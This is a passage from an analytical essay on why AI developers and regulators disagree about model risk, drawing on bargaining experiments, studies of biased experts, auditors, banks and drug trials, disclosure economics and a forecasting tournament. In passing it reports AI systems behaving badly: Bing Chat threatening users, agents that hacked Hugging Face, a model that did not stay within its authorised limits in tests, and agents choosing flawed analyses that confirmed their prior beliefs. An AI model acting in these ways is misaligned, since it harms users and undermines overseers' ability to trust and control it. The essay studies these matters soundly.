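Private information can stop a deal even when nobody is biased. Suppose a developer has seen tests that the regulator has not. The developer expects an arbiter to impose 2 weeks if the tests are reassuring and 10 if they are worrying. If each side would give up 4 weeks to avoid a fight, the developer will accept up to 6 weeks with reassuring tests and up to 14 with worrying ones. The regulator can be sure of a deal by demanding 6 weeks. If it demands 14, the developer will agree only if the tests are worrying. Otherwise the developer fights, the arbiter imposes 2 weeks, and the regulator also loses the equivalent of 4 weeks by fighting. A regulator that puts the chance of worrying tests above one half does better on average by demanding 14, so some honest developers with safe models will end up in a fight.

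Disclosure can solve this problem, but it does much less to reduce self-serving bias, which arose in the accident case even though both sides had the same file.

Economists have tried to determine whether optimism or one side's private information better explains real disputes. Colzani and Santos-Pinto cite Waldfogel's 1998 study of civil lawsuits, which supported optimism. Farmer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2004 about pay arbitration in Major League Baseball. But players and clubs argue largely from public statistics, so private information probably matters less there than in AI, where the developer ran the training and many of the tests.

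Bluffing may also cause negotiations to fail. A negotiator may claim to be ready for a fight to get better terms, and the claim works only if she sometimes follows through. The 1995 comparison rules out bluffing as the cause of the extra failures among pairs who knew their roles early, but bluffing may still explain some of the failures in both groups.

A negotiator may also refuse a good deal because of what it would mean for later ones. In the example where the regulator expects 9 weeks and the developer 3, suppose the developer believes that giving in voluntarily would add the equivalent of 3 weeks on future models. It will now accept at most 4 weeks, but the regulator still wants at least 5, so they can't reach a deal. An arbiter's ruling could also set a precedent, so this argument holds only if the developer thinks a voluntary concession would be more damaging. The accident-case experiments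 left this motive out, as Babcock and colleagues acknowledge.

All these explanations could apply to the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic's complaint about "verbal evidence" suggests private information, and its warning about how such recalls would affect future releases is a concern about precedent. Each side also read the jailbreak in a way that suited its position, which is consistent with self-serving bias. But honest disagreements can also match each side's interests, especially when a company has hired people who believe in its products and an agency has hired people who worry about threats. Nobody asked the Anthropic staff or the officials for a private estimate before they knew what outcome they wanted, so it is impossible to tell from the public record how much bias there was.

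### How far the experiments apply to AI

Most participants in these experiments were students who met for a single negotiation. Professional experience does not seem to reliably prevent the biases, since Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier research found them in practising lawyers too. Unlike the students, AI companies and governments deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them a reason to compromise and protect their reputations but also a history to disagree about.

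Dezső and Loewenstein tested how a shared history affects bargaining. Everyone completed a simple task, and coin tosses decided who got paid for it. In some pairs, a single toss paid one partner at the other's expense. In others, each partner had a separate toss, so one could be paid and the other not, but neither's pay depended on the other's. The two then earned money together in a quiz and bargained over how to divide it. Pairs in which one partner had won at the other's expense were less likely to reach an agreement. The losers thought they deserved compensation, and neutral observers agreed with them, but the winners thought the past was irrelevant.

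An AI company that has lost weeks of sales to an order it considers unjustified may likewise expect lenient treatment next time, while officials see no connection between the two cases. The earlier quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon may have had this effect, though a coin toss over a few dollars is very different from a dispute over national security.

Teams might be less biased than individuals, because colleagues can remind each other of forgotten facts, or more biased, because they share their employer's stake and can reassure one another. The experiments all paired individuals, so they do not settle this. The Pennsylvania survey comes closest, because its respondents led organisations that regularly negotiated with each other, and they still chose comparisons that favoured their own side.

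The accident case also had a right answer, in that a judge had already named a figure. No judge will ever reveal the true probability that a model would have caused a serious attack. If no attack happens, the developer can say that the model was safe and the official can say that the restrictions worked. The lack of a known answer probably leaves more room for bias, and it rules out paying people for accuracy, which the experimenters did to restrain bias. Even regular verdicts might not help much. Babcock and colleagues suspect that it would take many disappointing rulings to convince people that they had misjudged their case rather than had unfair judges.

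The biggest difference is that a regulator can sometimes impose its own view. If both sides know that it can and will order a 12-week delay, they expect the same outcome, even if the developer considers the model harmless. If each would concede 4 weeks to avoid a fight, any delay from 8 to 16 weeks would suit both. Disagreement about the risk then doesn't prevent a deal, but a wrong guess about what the regulator will do can. Anthropic may have made this mistake on 12 June, if the administration is right that officials first urged it to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

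A regulator with this power can still misjudge what the other side will accept. Kohnz (2006), in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, modelled negotiations in which one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and both sides have biased ideas of fairness. In her model, talks break down when the side making the offer does not realise that it is biased. An official in that position would see the terms as fair, expect the company to accept them, and interpret a refusal as bad faith. The company could then challenge the order in court. If the regulator's legal authority is uncertain, as some export-control experts thought it was in June, both sides would again be relying on their own predictions of how a judge will rule.

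## How an assessor's interests shape risk assessments

In the accident-case experiments, both sides read a file that somebody else had prepared. An AI company that assesses its own model produces the evidence itself, because it picks the tests, runs them and writes up the results. If its choices favour the result it wants, knowingly or not, it has produced a motivated assessment. Such an assessment may contain no false statements, because each choice may be defensible.

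### Where interest can enter

Testers can't safely let a model attack a real power grid, so they have to choose substitute exercises. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) warn in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers may choose exercises less likely to reveal a dangerous ability, because people tend to look for evidence that fits what they already believe. An official who wants a restriction could choose exercises so easy that passing them is little evidence of a dangerous ability.

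Testers then decide how much effort to put into testing the model. Testing with little computing power and time can produce a reassuring result without anyone cheating. The choice of baseline for marginal risk can also bias the result.

An assessor's interests can affect the decision to stop testing, though this gets less attention. People tend to accept a welcome result and double-check an unwelcome one, which looks like diligence. Suppose a safety test is so noisy that a dangerous model passes it 30% of the time. If the testers accept every pass but repeat the test once after a failure and use the second result, the dangerous model passes 51% of the time ($0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3$). Testers who accepted every failure and repeated the test once after a pass would cut this to 9% ($0.3 \times 0.3$). Both teams could truthfully report that they had double-checked surprising results.

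An assessor must also word the conclusion, and can describe the same results as "we have no evidence of this ability" or "we cannot rule out this ability." OpenAI relied on both standards in its report on GPT-5.3-Codex.

Companies also choose what to tell outsiders. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a web assistant announced by Microsoft in February 2023, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the choices that led to them. Casper and colleagues think a report would have helped researchers considerably but would not have helped Microsoft's public relations.

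### Experts who knew which side had hired them

The best evidence that an employer can sway a risk assessment comes from forensic psychology. American courts use experts to judge how likely a sexual offender is to offend again. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to make such judgments, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

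The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes an elaborate deception. Researchers offered experienced practitioners a two-day workshop on the assessment tools if they agreed to do paid consulting for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. Weeks later, the practitioners returned, met a real attorney and scored the offenders, all using the same four files.

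Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reported that prosecution scores were about 3 points higher on average, and that the gap exceeded 6 points in nearly a third of pairings. These figures must refer to the psychopathy checklist, which runs to 40 points, because the other tool's scale is too short.

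*Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that not every expert showed the bias and that it was much larger on the more subjective of the two tools. If the same is true of AI, a developer's interest should affect a red team's written judgment more than the score on a test with fixed answers. But the hardest questions about a model, such as whether it could act alone for long periods, mostly depend on judgment.

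People are also poor at noticing this bias in themselves. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* cites surveys in which forensic evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and suggested willpower and introspection as remedies.

Auditors have a similar conflict of interest, because the company whose accounts they check is also their client. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those imagining they worked for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those imagining they worked for the investor. They also valued the company somewhat more favourably,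 but that difference was not statistically significant.

The effect of eight percentage points is modest, but it might be larger in real audits. Nobody in the experiment had a real client to please. The auditors were also on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction.

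Moore and colleagues then ran two experiments with people recruited around two universities. In both, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a company, each with an agent. After advising their side, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value and earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. In the first experiment, sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents realised that their roles had influenced them, but they estimated that this influence explained only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

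How the agents were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates. Even agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, leaned towards the person they worked for. An evaluator at an AI company may therefore lean towards the company's view even without owning shares in it. But the experiment had only 56 agents across three pay schemes, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

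### Banks and drug companies

Banks are in a position closer to that of AI developers, because regulators let them use their own risk estimates to determine their obligations. A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, and riskier loans require more of it. Under the Basel rules, an international standard for bank regulation, large banks can calculate the risk with internal models. A lower estimate lets the bank lend more, much as a lower capability rating can let an AI developer avoid expensive safeguards.

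Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used records of individual loans in Germany to study what happened when banks began using their own models. They found that banks systematically underreported risk. In an earlier version of the study, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks' estimates, so a bank that expected 20 defaults in 1,000 loans would have seen 25 to 30.

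Bad luck or a weak economy could also make forecasts too low. But Behn and colleagues found that the underreporting was worse at banks that gained more from it, which bad luck would not explain. According to the 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation*, banks also charged higher interest rates on loans made under the new system, even though they reported less risk on them. This suggests that the banks knew these loans were riskier, and that at least some of the underreporting was therefore misstatement rather than self-deception.

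Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied loans that groups of American banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from a low estimate, tended to report a lower risk of default than their partners did. Because the banks sharing a loan were judging the same borrower, differences between borrowers cannot explain this gap.

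A bad estimate can also be an honest mistake. Colliard (2015) mentions that Goldman Sachs suffered several losses in a row in August 2007 that its models implied would happen once every $10^{135}$ years. The models assumed that gains and losses followed a bell curve, which makes extreme losses look almost impossible, so a poor choice of statistics could explain the error without any wish to mislead. AI developers can likewise underestimate a danger simply because their tests are bad.

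Drug companies fund many of the trials of their own products. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical research, compared industry-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Industry-funded studies were about 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks of trial quality did not explain the difference. Industry-funded studies did about as well as the others on most of these checks, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment.

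Jonathan Sterne, a medical statistician, argued in 2013 that Cochrane should not count industry funding as a flaw in itself and that reviewers should look for the specific problems it might cause, such as unreported results. Industry-funded trials may also get better results partly because companies pay for large trials only of drugs that already look promising. Even so, a well-run trial can mislead if it compares a new drug with a weak alternative, and so can a well-run AI evaluation if the developer picks a convenient baseline.

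### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways, and some AI researchers want developers to write them for frontier models. In the example Barrett and colleagues analyse, the main claim is that releasing a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support it: the model would not help attackers who use conventional methods, and it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

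Barrett and colleagues call writing a safety case "an example of motivated reasoning". Psychologists distinguish reasoning to find the right answer from reasoning to reach a particular one. A developer's team may do the latter, because its job is to show that the system is safe. The team's argument may still be correct, and because it is written down, critics can challenge specific steps, which they can't do with an unexplained judgment.

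Small amounts of optimism can add up in such an argument. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment with seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each part. If each part really warranted only 95% confidence, the conclusion would warrant only about 70%. A team that was overconfident by four percentage points about each part would therefore be overconfident by 25 points about the conclusion. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent.

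Barrett and colleagues recommend assigning people to find flaws in a developer's safety case, because they don't expect developers to overcome their bias by trying harder. The team would first criticize its own argument, for instance by imagining that the safety case had failed and asking why. Colleagues who had not worked on it would then look for flaws, and outside reviewers would do the same. After each round, the team would revise the argument and record any doubts it could not resolve. A checklist would remind the team to ask, for example, whether it had looked for evidence against its own claims.

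They expect the opposing biases to roughly cancel out, as those of prosecution and defence lawyers do in court. The experiments by Moore and colleagues give this idea some support. The midpoint between the buyers' and sellers' agents' average valuations was $13.7 million in one experiment and $13.9 million in the other, close to the experts' $14 million. But those were averages over dozens of people, and any one pair of agents could have been far off. The agents on both sides had also read the same material, whereas a developer's critics usually see what the developer shows them. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

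Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved in the review credited the finding partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

### AI models as assessors

Developers increasingly ask AI models to make judgments of this kind. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, and noted that its own models had made the ratings behind that figure. A model owns no shares in the company, but its training may still bias its judgments.

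In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (August 2026), Yang tested whether four AI agents would draw different conclusions from identical data under different labels. In the medical task, the agents used data on 20,000 invented patients to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang labelled the exposure alcohol in some runs, COVID-19 vaccination in others and "exposure X" in the rest. All four agents already considered alcohol a more likely cause than vaccination. The main experiment had 1,800 runs across this task and similar ones on election fraud and military forecasting.

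In the medical data, the exposure caused cancer. An agent could hide this effect by adjusting for doctor visits and medication that came after the exposure, which is a mistake because the exposure may have affected both. Yang also made a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistake made it look harmful. The table shows how often each agent's final answer relied on the mistaken analysis.

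| Agent | Real harm, labelled alcohol | Real harm, labelled vaccine | No harm, labelled alcohol | No harm, labelled vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 and Gemini made the mistake more often when it produced the answer they already expected. If they had only thought that the two exposures called for different methods, they would have preferred the same method for each exposure in both datasets. When the data showed real harm and the exposure was labeled vaccination, all four agents also ran more commands after reaching the correct analysis, which resembles the habit of double-checking unwelcome results. Yang still calls the evidence for motivated reasoning only suggestive, partly because the pattern was clearest in the medical task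 and weaker in the other two.

Clearer instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it. GLM-5.2 recognised the real harm from the vaccine in 12% of runs at first, 28% after Yang specified which effect to estimate, and 46% after Yang also pointed out that the visits and medication came after the exposure. With the alcohol label, it recognised the harm every time. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in the medical task, apparently because it often applied a fixed rule regardless of the interim results.

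The agents leaned towards their prior beliefs rather than their makers' interests, but Yang did not test whether Claude judges Anthropic's models more favourably than OpenAI's. An easy test would be to give a model the same evaluation records under different company names. Until someone runs that test, a developer's use of its own model as a rater is a reason to ask for a second rater, but it doesn't show that the ratings are wrong.

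### Officials have interests too

An official who clears a model that later helps someone attack a hospital can expect hearings and bad press. If the official blocks a harmless model, the company will complain, but the people who would have benefited may never know what they missed. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to overestimate risk. Critics often say this about medicines regulators, and it probably applies to AI, but apparently no study has measured it among AI officials. Testing staff also have a professional interest in finding dangers, since a testing centre that repeatedly finds none may struggle to justify its budget.

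Political pressure can push the other way, and in the United States it has come from officials with different aims. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the new executive order. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the assessments to give more weight to security. David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

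CNA reported that the three senior officials whom the White House planned in October to move out of the centre would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. AP reported in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

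None of these reports shows that anyone changed a finding. But in experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents favoured the people they worked for without being told to, and CAISSI's staff could do the same if they know what the White House wants to hear. It is hard to predict which way they would lean, because Cairncross wants more attention to security while President Trump has promised never to "stifle" AI. Outsiders can't look for a pattern because the centre's assessments are no longer public.

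In an earlier example, the Trump White House placed two political appointees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in June 2020 to try to control what the agency published about the coronavirus, according to AP's *White House puts political operatives at CDC to try to control info*. Neither had a background in public health. The White House had already shelved the agency's detailed guidelines for reopening communities. AP could not establish how much the two appointees had affected the agency's work.

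Officials may also distrust a particular company. Hindustan Times reported that the White House forced out a former Anthropic researcher days after he took charge of CAISI in April, and that some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk may have added to the distrust, but no public evidence shows that it affected how officials judged the company's models.

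### Developers can gain from danger

Companies sometimes play down danger. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by insisting that the evidence was too weak to act on, and see signs of the same strategy in AI. They point out that a prominent article calling for "evidence-based AI policy" had seventeen authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to companies. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Casper and colleagues themselves favour regulation. An undisclosed tie is a reason to read an argument more carefully, but it does not prove the argument wrong.

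But an AI company can also profit from warning about risk. A company that calls its model too dangerous for general release is advertising how capable the model is. Strict rules may hurt smaller competitors more than a large company that already has a safety department. In 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would benefit it. Interests may also differ within a company, since finding a serious danger gives the safety team more influence but leaves the sales team with one less product to sell.

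A company loses little by issuing a warning, so actions that sacrifice sales are better evidence of what it believes. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Both decisions delayed products in a highly competitive market, which is hard to explain if OpenAI always understates risk. They also count against the theory that its warnings are just marketing, because a company gets most of the publicity from the warning and little more from giving up sales.

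Even these decisions do not prove that OpenAI judged the risk impartially. After its agents had hacked Hugging Face, lawsuits and new restrictions from another incident could have hurt the company far more than a delay. Its interests had therefore moved closer to the public's, at least for a while. A developer's bias may change from month to month, so outsiders can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to the risk the company reports.

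### Telling bias from expertise

Company staff have usually worked with a model longer than any official has, so if they rate a danger lower than the government does, it may be because they know more. Their self-interest is a reason for outsiders to check the rating, but outsiders need other evidence to tell whether it is biased.

To test whether interests shape assessments, researchers can have people with different interests judge the same thing. In real cases about sexual offenders, state experts gave much higher psychopathy scores than defence experts. Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012), in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, compared both sets of scores with those of independent raters. For AI, researchers could copy the design of Murrie and colleagues by giving evaluators at several companies the same test records, telling half that the model was their own company's and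 half that it was a competitor's, and comparing the ratings. Differences in expertise could not explain a gap between the two groups.

Forecasts are another way to check for bias. Nobody can wait for a catastrophe to see who was right, but developers and officials could predict smaller things, such as how soon someone will break a new safeguard or how the next model will score on a cyber test. An expert makes errors in both directions, so if a company's forecasts keep erring on the reassuring side, its optimism probably doesn't come from expertise.

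Outsiders can also watch whether an assessor changes methods when the results change. A developer would find it hard to justify counting a model's cheating as a failure when assessing danger but as a success when advertising the model's skill. If a company publicly calls a model low-risk but won't let its own staff use it without heavy monitoring, it may believe the risk is higher than it says, just as the German banks' interest rates revealed more than their reported risk did.

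The German study also examined whether the error grew with the assessor's gain. In AI, the equivalent would be a suspicious number of ratings just below the threshold for expensive safeguards. But a developer releases only a few frontier models a year, whereas banks make thousands of loans, so it would take a long time to distinguish such a pattern from chance.

Some apparent bias may come from which jobs people choose to take. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about work on death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone. None would work only for the prosecution. Similarly, AI researchers who fear the technology may avoid some companies, and those who think the fears are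 exaggerated may avoid government testing. Murrie and colleagues could rule out this explanation because they assigned each expert to a side. Nobody assigns researchers to AI companies and government agencies, so a difference between their ratings could come from the views they arrived with, loyalty to their employer, or what they learned on the job.

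## Whether sharing evaluation data narrows disagreement

When a developer hands over its test records, the regulator learns new facts. But its prior beliefs about the risk, its view of what the tests measure, and the losses it worries about may all stay the same. Sharing the records can therefore remove only the part of a disagreement that came from the missing facts.

Suppose a developer starts with a 5% probability that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack without help (odds of 1 to 19), and an official starts with 20% (odds of 1 to 4). The developer then runs a private test and gets a result that it considers ten times more probable if the model is harmless. Its odds fall to 1 to 190, so the official's odds are now 47.5 times as high. This gap has two parts:

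$$\frac{\text{official's odds}}{\text{developer's odds}} = \frac{\text{official's prior odds}}{\text{developer's prior odds}} \times \frac{L_O}{L_D}$$

Here $L_O$ and $L_D$ are the likelihood ratios that the official and the developer give the test. The developer's is 0.1. The official's is 1 until he sees the result, so the second fraction starts at 10. If he sees the result and interprets it as the developer does, the second fraction becomes 1 and his estimate falls from 20% to 2.4%. If he thinks the test was weak and gives it a ratio of 0.5, his estimate falls only to 11%. In both cases the first fraction stays at 4.75, because sharing the test doesn't change the priors.

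### Why a developer might disclose everything

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers may reveal everything they know about a product even if no law requires it. Their argument holds only if sellers can prove their claims at no cost and buyers know that the sellers have the information.

Suppose a developer estimates from its tests that the yearly risk of a serious attack is 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5%, and the regulator considers these figures equally likely before the developer discloses anything. The developer can prove its figure or say nothing, but it can't fake one. It wants the regulator's estimate to be as low as possible.

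| Developers still silent | Regulator's estimate if a developer is silent | Who would now rather disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 3% | Those with 1% or 2% |
| 3% to 5% | 4% | Those with 3% |
| 4% and 5% | 4.5% | Those with 4% |
| 5% | 5% | Nobody gains or loses |

The regulator concludes that a developer that stays silent about its evaluation must have the worst result, so every developer with a better one discloses it. If frontier AI worked this way, governments would hardly need disclosure laws.

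### Why a developer can still stay silent

The argument depends on the regulator knowing that a result exists. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the developer never ran the test, and that a developer without a result cannot prove that it has none. Developers with results of 1%, 2% or 3% still disclose them, but those with 4% or 5% stay silent because the regulator cannot distinguish them from developers that never ran the test. The regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is about 3.4%, so the most dangerous models appear only slightly riskier than average.

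A developer can also run ten tests and disclose only the three that look best. All three may be genuine, and the regulator can check every number in them without learning about the other seven. Medical journals faced this problem with drug trials, and since 2005 the leading ones have refused to publish a trial unless its sponsor registered it before enrolling patients. A register of planned AI evaluations would work the same way, although an evaluation is much easier to run in secret than a trial with hundreds of patients.

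Developers can share results only from tests that have been run, and a law that forces companies to publish every result can lead them to run fewer tests, as Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985. In their model, a seller who is free to keep quiet tests its product anyway, because buyers would assume that a silent seller had tested it and was hiding something. Once the law requires publication, a seller can avoid bad news by not testing, and buyers can no longer assume that its silence hides a bad result. The result assumes that testing costs little and that buyers are suspicious, so it is more of a warning than a prediction. A regulator can avoid the problem by specifying which tests a developer must run.

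Some results are also dangerous to share. A transcript in which a model writes a working attack is useful to attackers, and details of how a developer trained or prompted its model are useful to competitors. When a company withholds a transcript, outsiders can't tell whether it did so for one of these reasons or to avoid embarrassment. Confidential channels help with the security concern, and the US testing agreements already allow for classified work. These channels help less with the concern about competitors if the company expects leaks.

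### Claims that nobody can check

Developers often can't prove a claim, or choose not to. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied this case, which economists call cheap talk. They found that the listener can learn more when the two sides' interests match more closely.

Suppose the right delay for a model is somewhere between 0 and 10 weeks, and only the developer knows where. The regulator wants the right delay, the developer wants one week less, and each thinks a delay that is too long is as bad as one that is too short by the same amount. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would always report one week less than the right delay. The regulator would learn to add a week, the developer would then subtract two, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the figures.

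A vaguer statement can still be credible. If the developer says only whether the right delay is below or above 7 weeks, the regulator imposes 3.5 weeks in the first case and 8.5 in the second, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose model warrants exactly 7 weeks wants 6, which is halfway between 3.5 and 8.5, so it has no preference between them. Developers with safer models prefer 3.5 weeks and those with more dangerous models prefer 8.5, so they all tell the truth.

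If the developer wants a delay one week shorter than the regulator does, it can credibly use at most two categories. If it wants a delay at least 2.5 weeks shorter, even two categories aren't credible, and the regulator would do best to ignore whatever the developer says. The model leaves out real developers' need to protect their reputations and the laws against false statements. Even so, a regulator gains much more from being able to check a few claims than from hearing many.

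### Regulating without agreement

A regulator with enough power may not need to agree with the developer. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models a developer and a regulator who honestly disagree about risk. The developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, who can't observe the developer's beliefs.

The model has two periods. In the first, the developer can release its product to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to produce information about the harm but exposes more people to it. In the second period, both sides see the trial's results and someone decides whether to release the product widely. The developer bears only a small part of any harm to others, so without regulation it releases too much.

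Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the harm. A tax on realised harm works perfectly if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. Suppose instead, in an invented example, that each user would pay $100 for the product, and that the regulator expects each user to cause $150 of harm to other people while the developer expects $30. The developer releases the product because it expects to pay only $30 in tax per user, although the regulator expects a net loss of $50 per user.

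The regulator could instead charge upfront for the harm it expects. A charge of $150 would stop the wide release, but the trial is harder to tax correctly. An optimistic developer thinks the trial will probably clear its product, so it values the trial more and wants to enrol more users than the regulator would. The tax that corrects this has to be higher for more optimistic developers, who could then save money by pretending to be worried. If the regulator charges everyone the same rate, some trials will be too large and others too small.

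Guerreiro and colleagues propose capping the number of users in a product's trial, then deciding whether to approve the product or withdraw it. Every developer in their model wants at least as many trial users as the regulator does, so each enrols exactly the number the cap allows. The regulator therefore gets the trial it wants without knowing what any developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues see Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 as a voluntary version of such a trial.

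The proposal depends on the regulator's judgment, because the model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs. An overly fearful regulator following the same rule would block useful products. The model also assumes that the developer can withdraw the product after the trial, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. Finally, it assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, but one capable attacker among a few hundred trial users could do more damage than a million ordinary customers.

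In the model, the developer can't hide the trial's results, so it can't undermine disclosure by staying silent, as it can when disclosure is voluntary. The trial is valuable because it produces information that neither side had. If the two sides still disagree afterwards, the regulator decides, because it can refuse approval. The American testing scheme gives officials no such power, so they have to rely much more on persuasion.

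### Two people reading the same studies

Psychologists have tested whether shared evidence persuades people. In the best-known experiment, published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. All of them read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. The experimenters swapped the methods of the two studies for half the students, so that neither conclusion always came with the better method.

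Students on both sides thought the study supporting their own view was better done and more convincing. At the end, supporters of the death penalty said they had come to favour it more, and opponents said they had come to oppose it more. If developers and officials reacted the same way, sharing mixed test results would drive them further apart.

Later work gives more support to the finding that people favour congenial studies than to the finding that reading evidence makes their views more extreme. In 1993 Arthur Miller and colleagues again found that people rated congenial studies more highly and reported becoming more extreme, but their attitudes measured before and after reading did not show the same shift. Much of the polarisation seems to come from asking people how they have changed. In 2020 Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported three much larger survey experiments, on gun control,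 the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no sign that unwelcome evidence made people hold their original views more strongly.

Rating an unwelcome study more harshly can be reasonable. Someone with good reasons to expect one result should suspect an error when a single study finds the opposite, just as an engineer checks the thermometer before believing that water has boiled at 60 degrees. The harsher rating becomes a problem when the original belief had little support, or when people use the same belief to dismiss one study after another.

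Sharing test results probably won't make developers and officials more extreme. But both sides may well move a little in the same direction, leaving the gap between them about as wide. Similarly, in the accident-case experiments, plaintiffs and defendants given identical files still made very different predictions.

### Four months of argument about extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested a situation closer to the AI dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to predict rare and distant events, ran it from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on threats such as AI and nuclear war and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up of only experts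 or only superforecasters, and most put in dozens of hours. Later stages mixed the two groups. FRI rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate.

Discussions between AI experts and superforecasters did very little to narrow their disagreement about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that "neither side materially moved the other's views". At the end of the discussions, the median AI expert put the chance at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

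Karger and colleagues say that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the outcome could not embarrass them for decades. The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

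Other explanations are less psychological. Some participants complained afterwards that few people in their groups joined in and that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions. One superforecaster thought the talks had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. The two groups also came from different circles. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long warned about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

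The tournament is better evidence about sharing arguments than about sharing data, because no participant had private test results to reveal and no test available in 2022 could have provided much evidence about extinction by 2100. A developer and a regulator who disagree about whether a jailbreak works face an easier question.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, FRI's later check of the tournament, found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions that had since resolved and their beliefs about existential risk, so neither the sceptics nor the worried experts can claim that their record vindicates them. The two sides also remained far apart after a smaller follow-up, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

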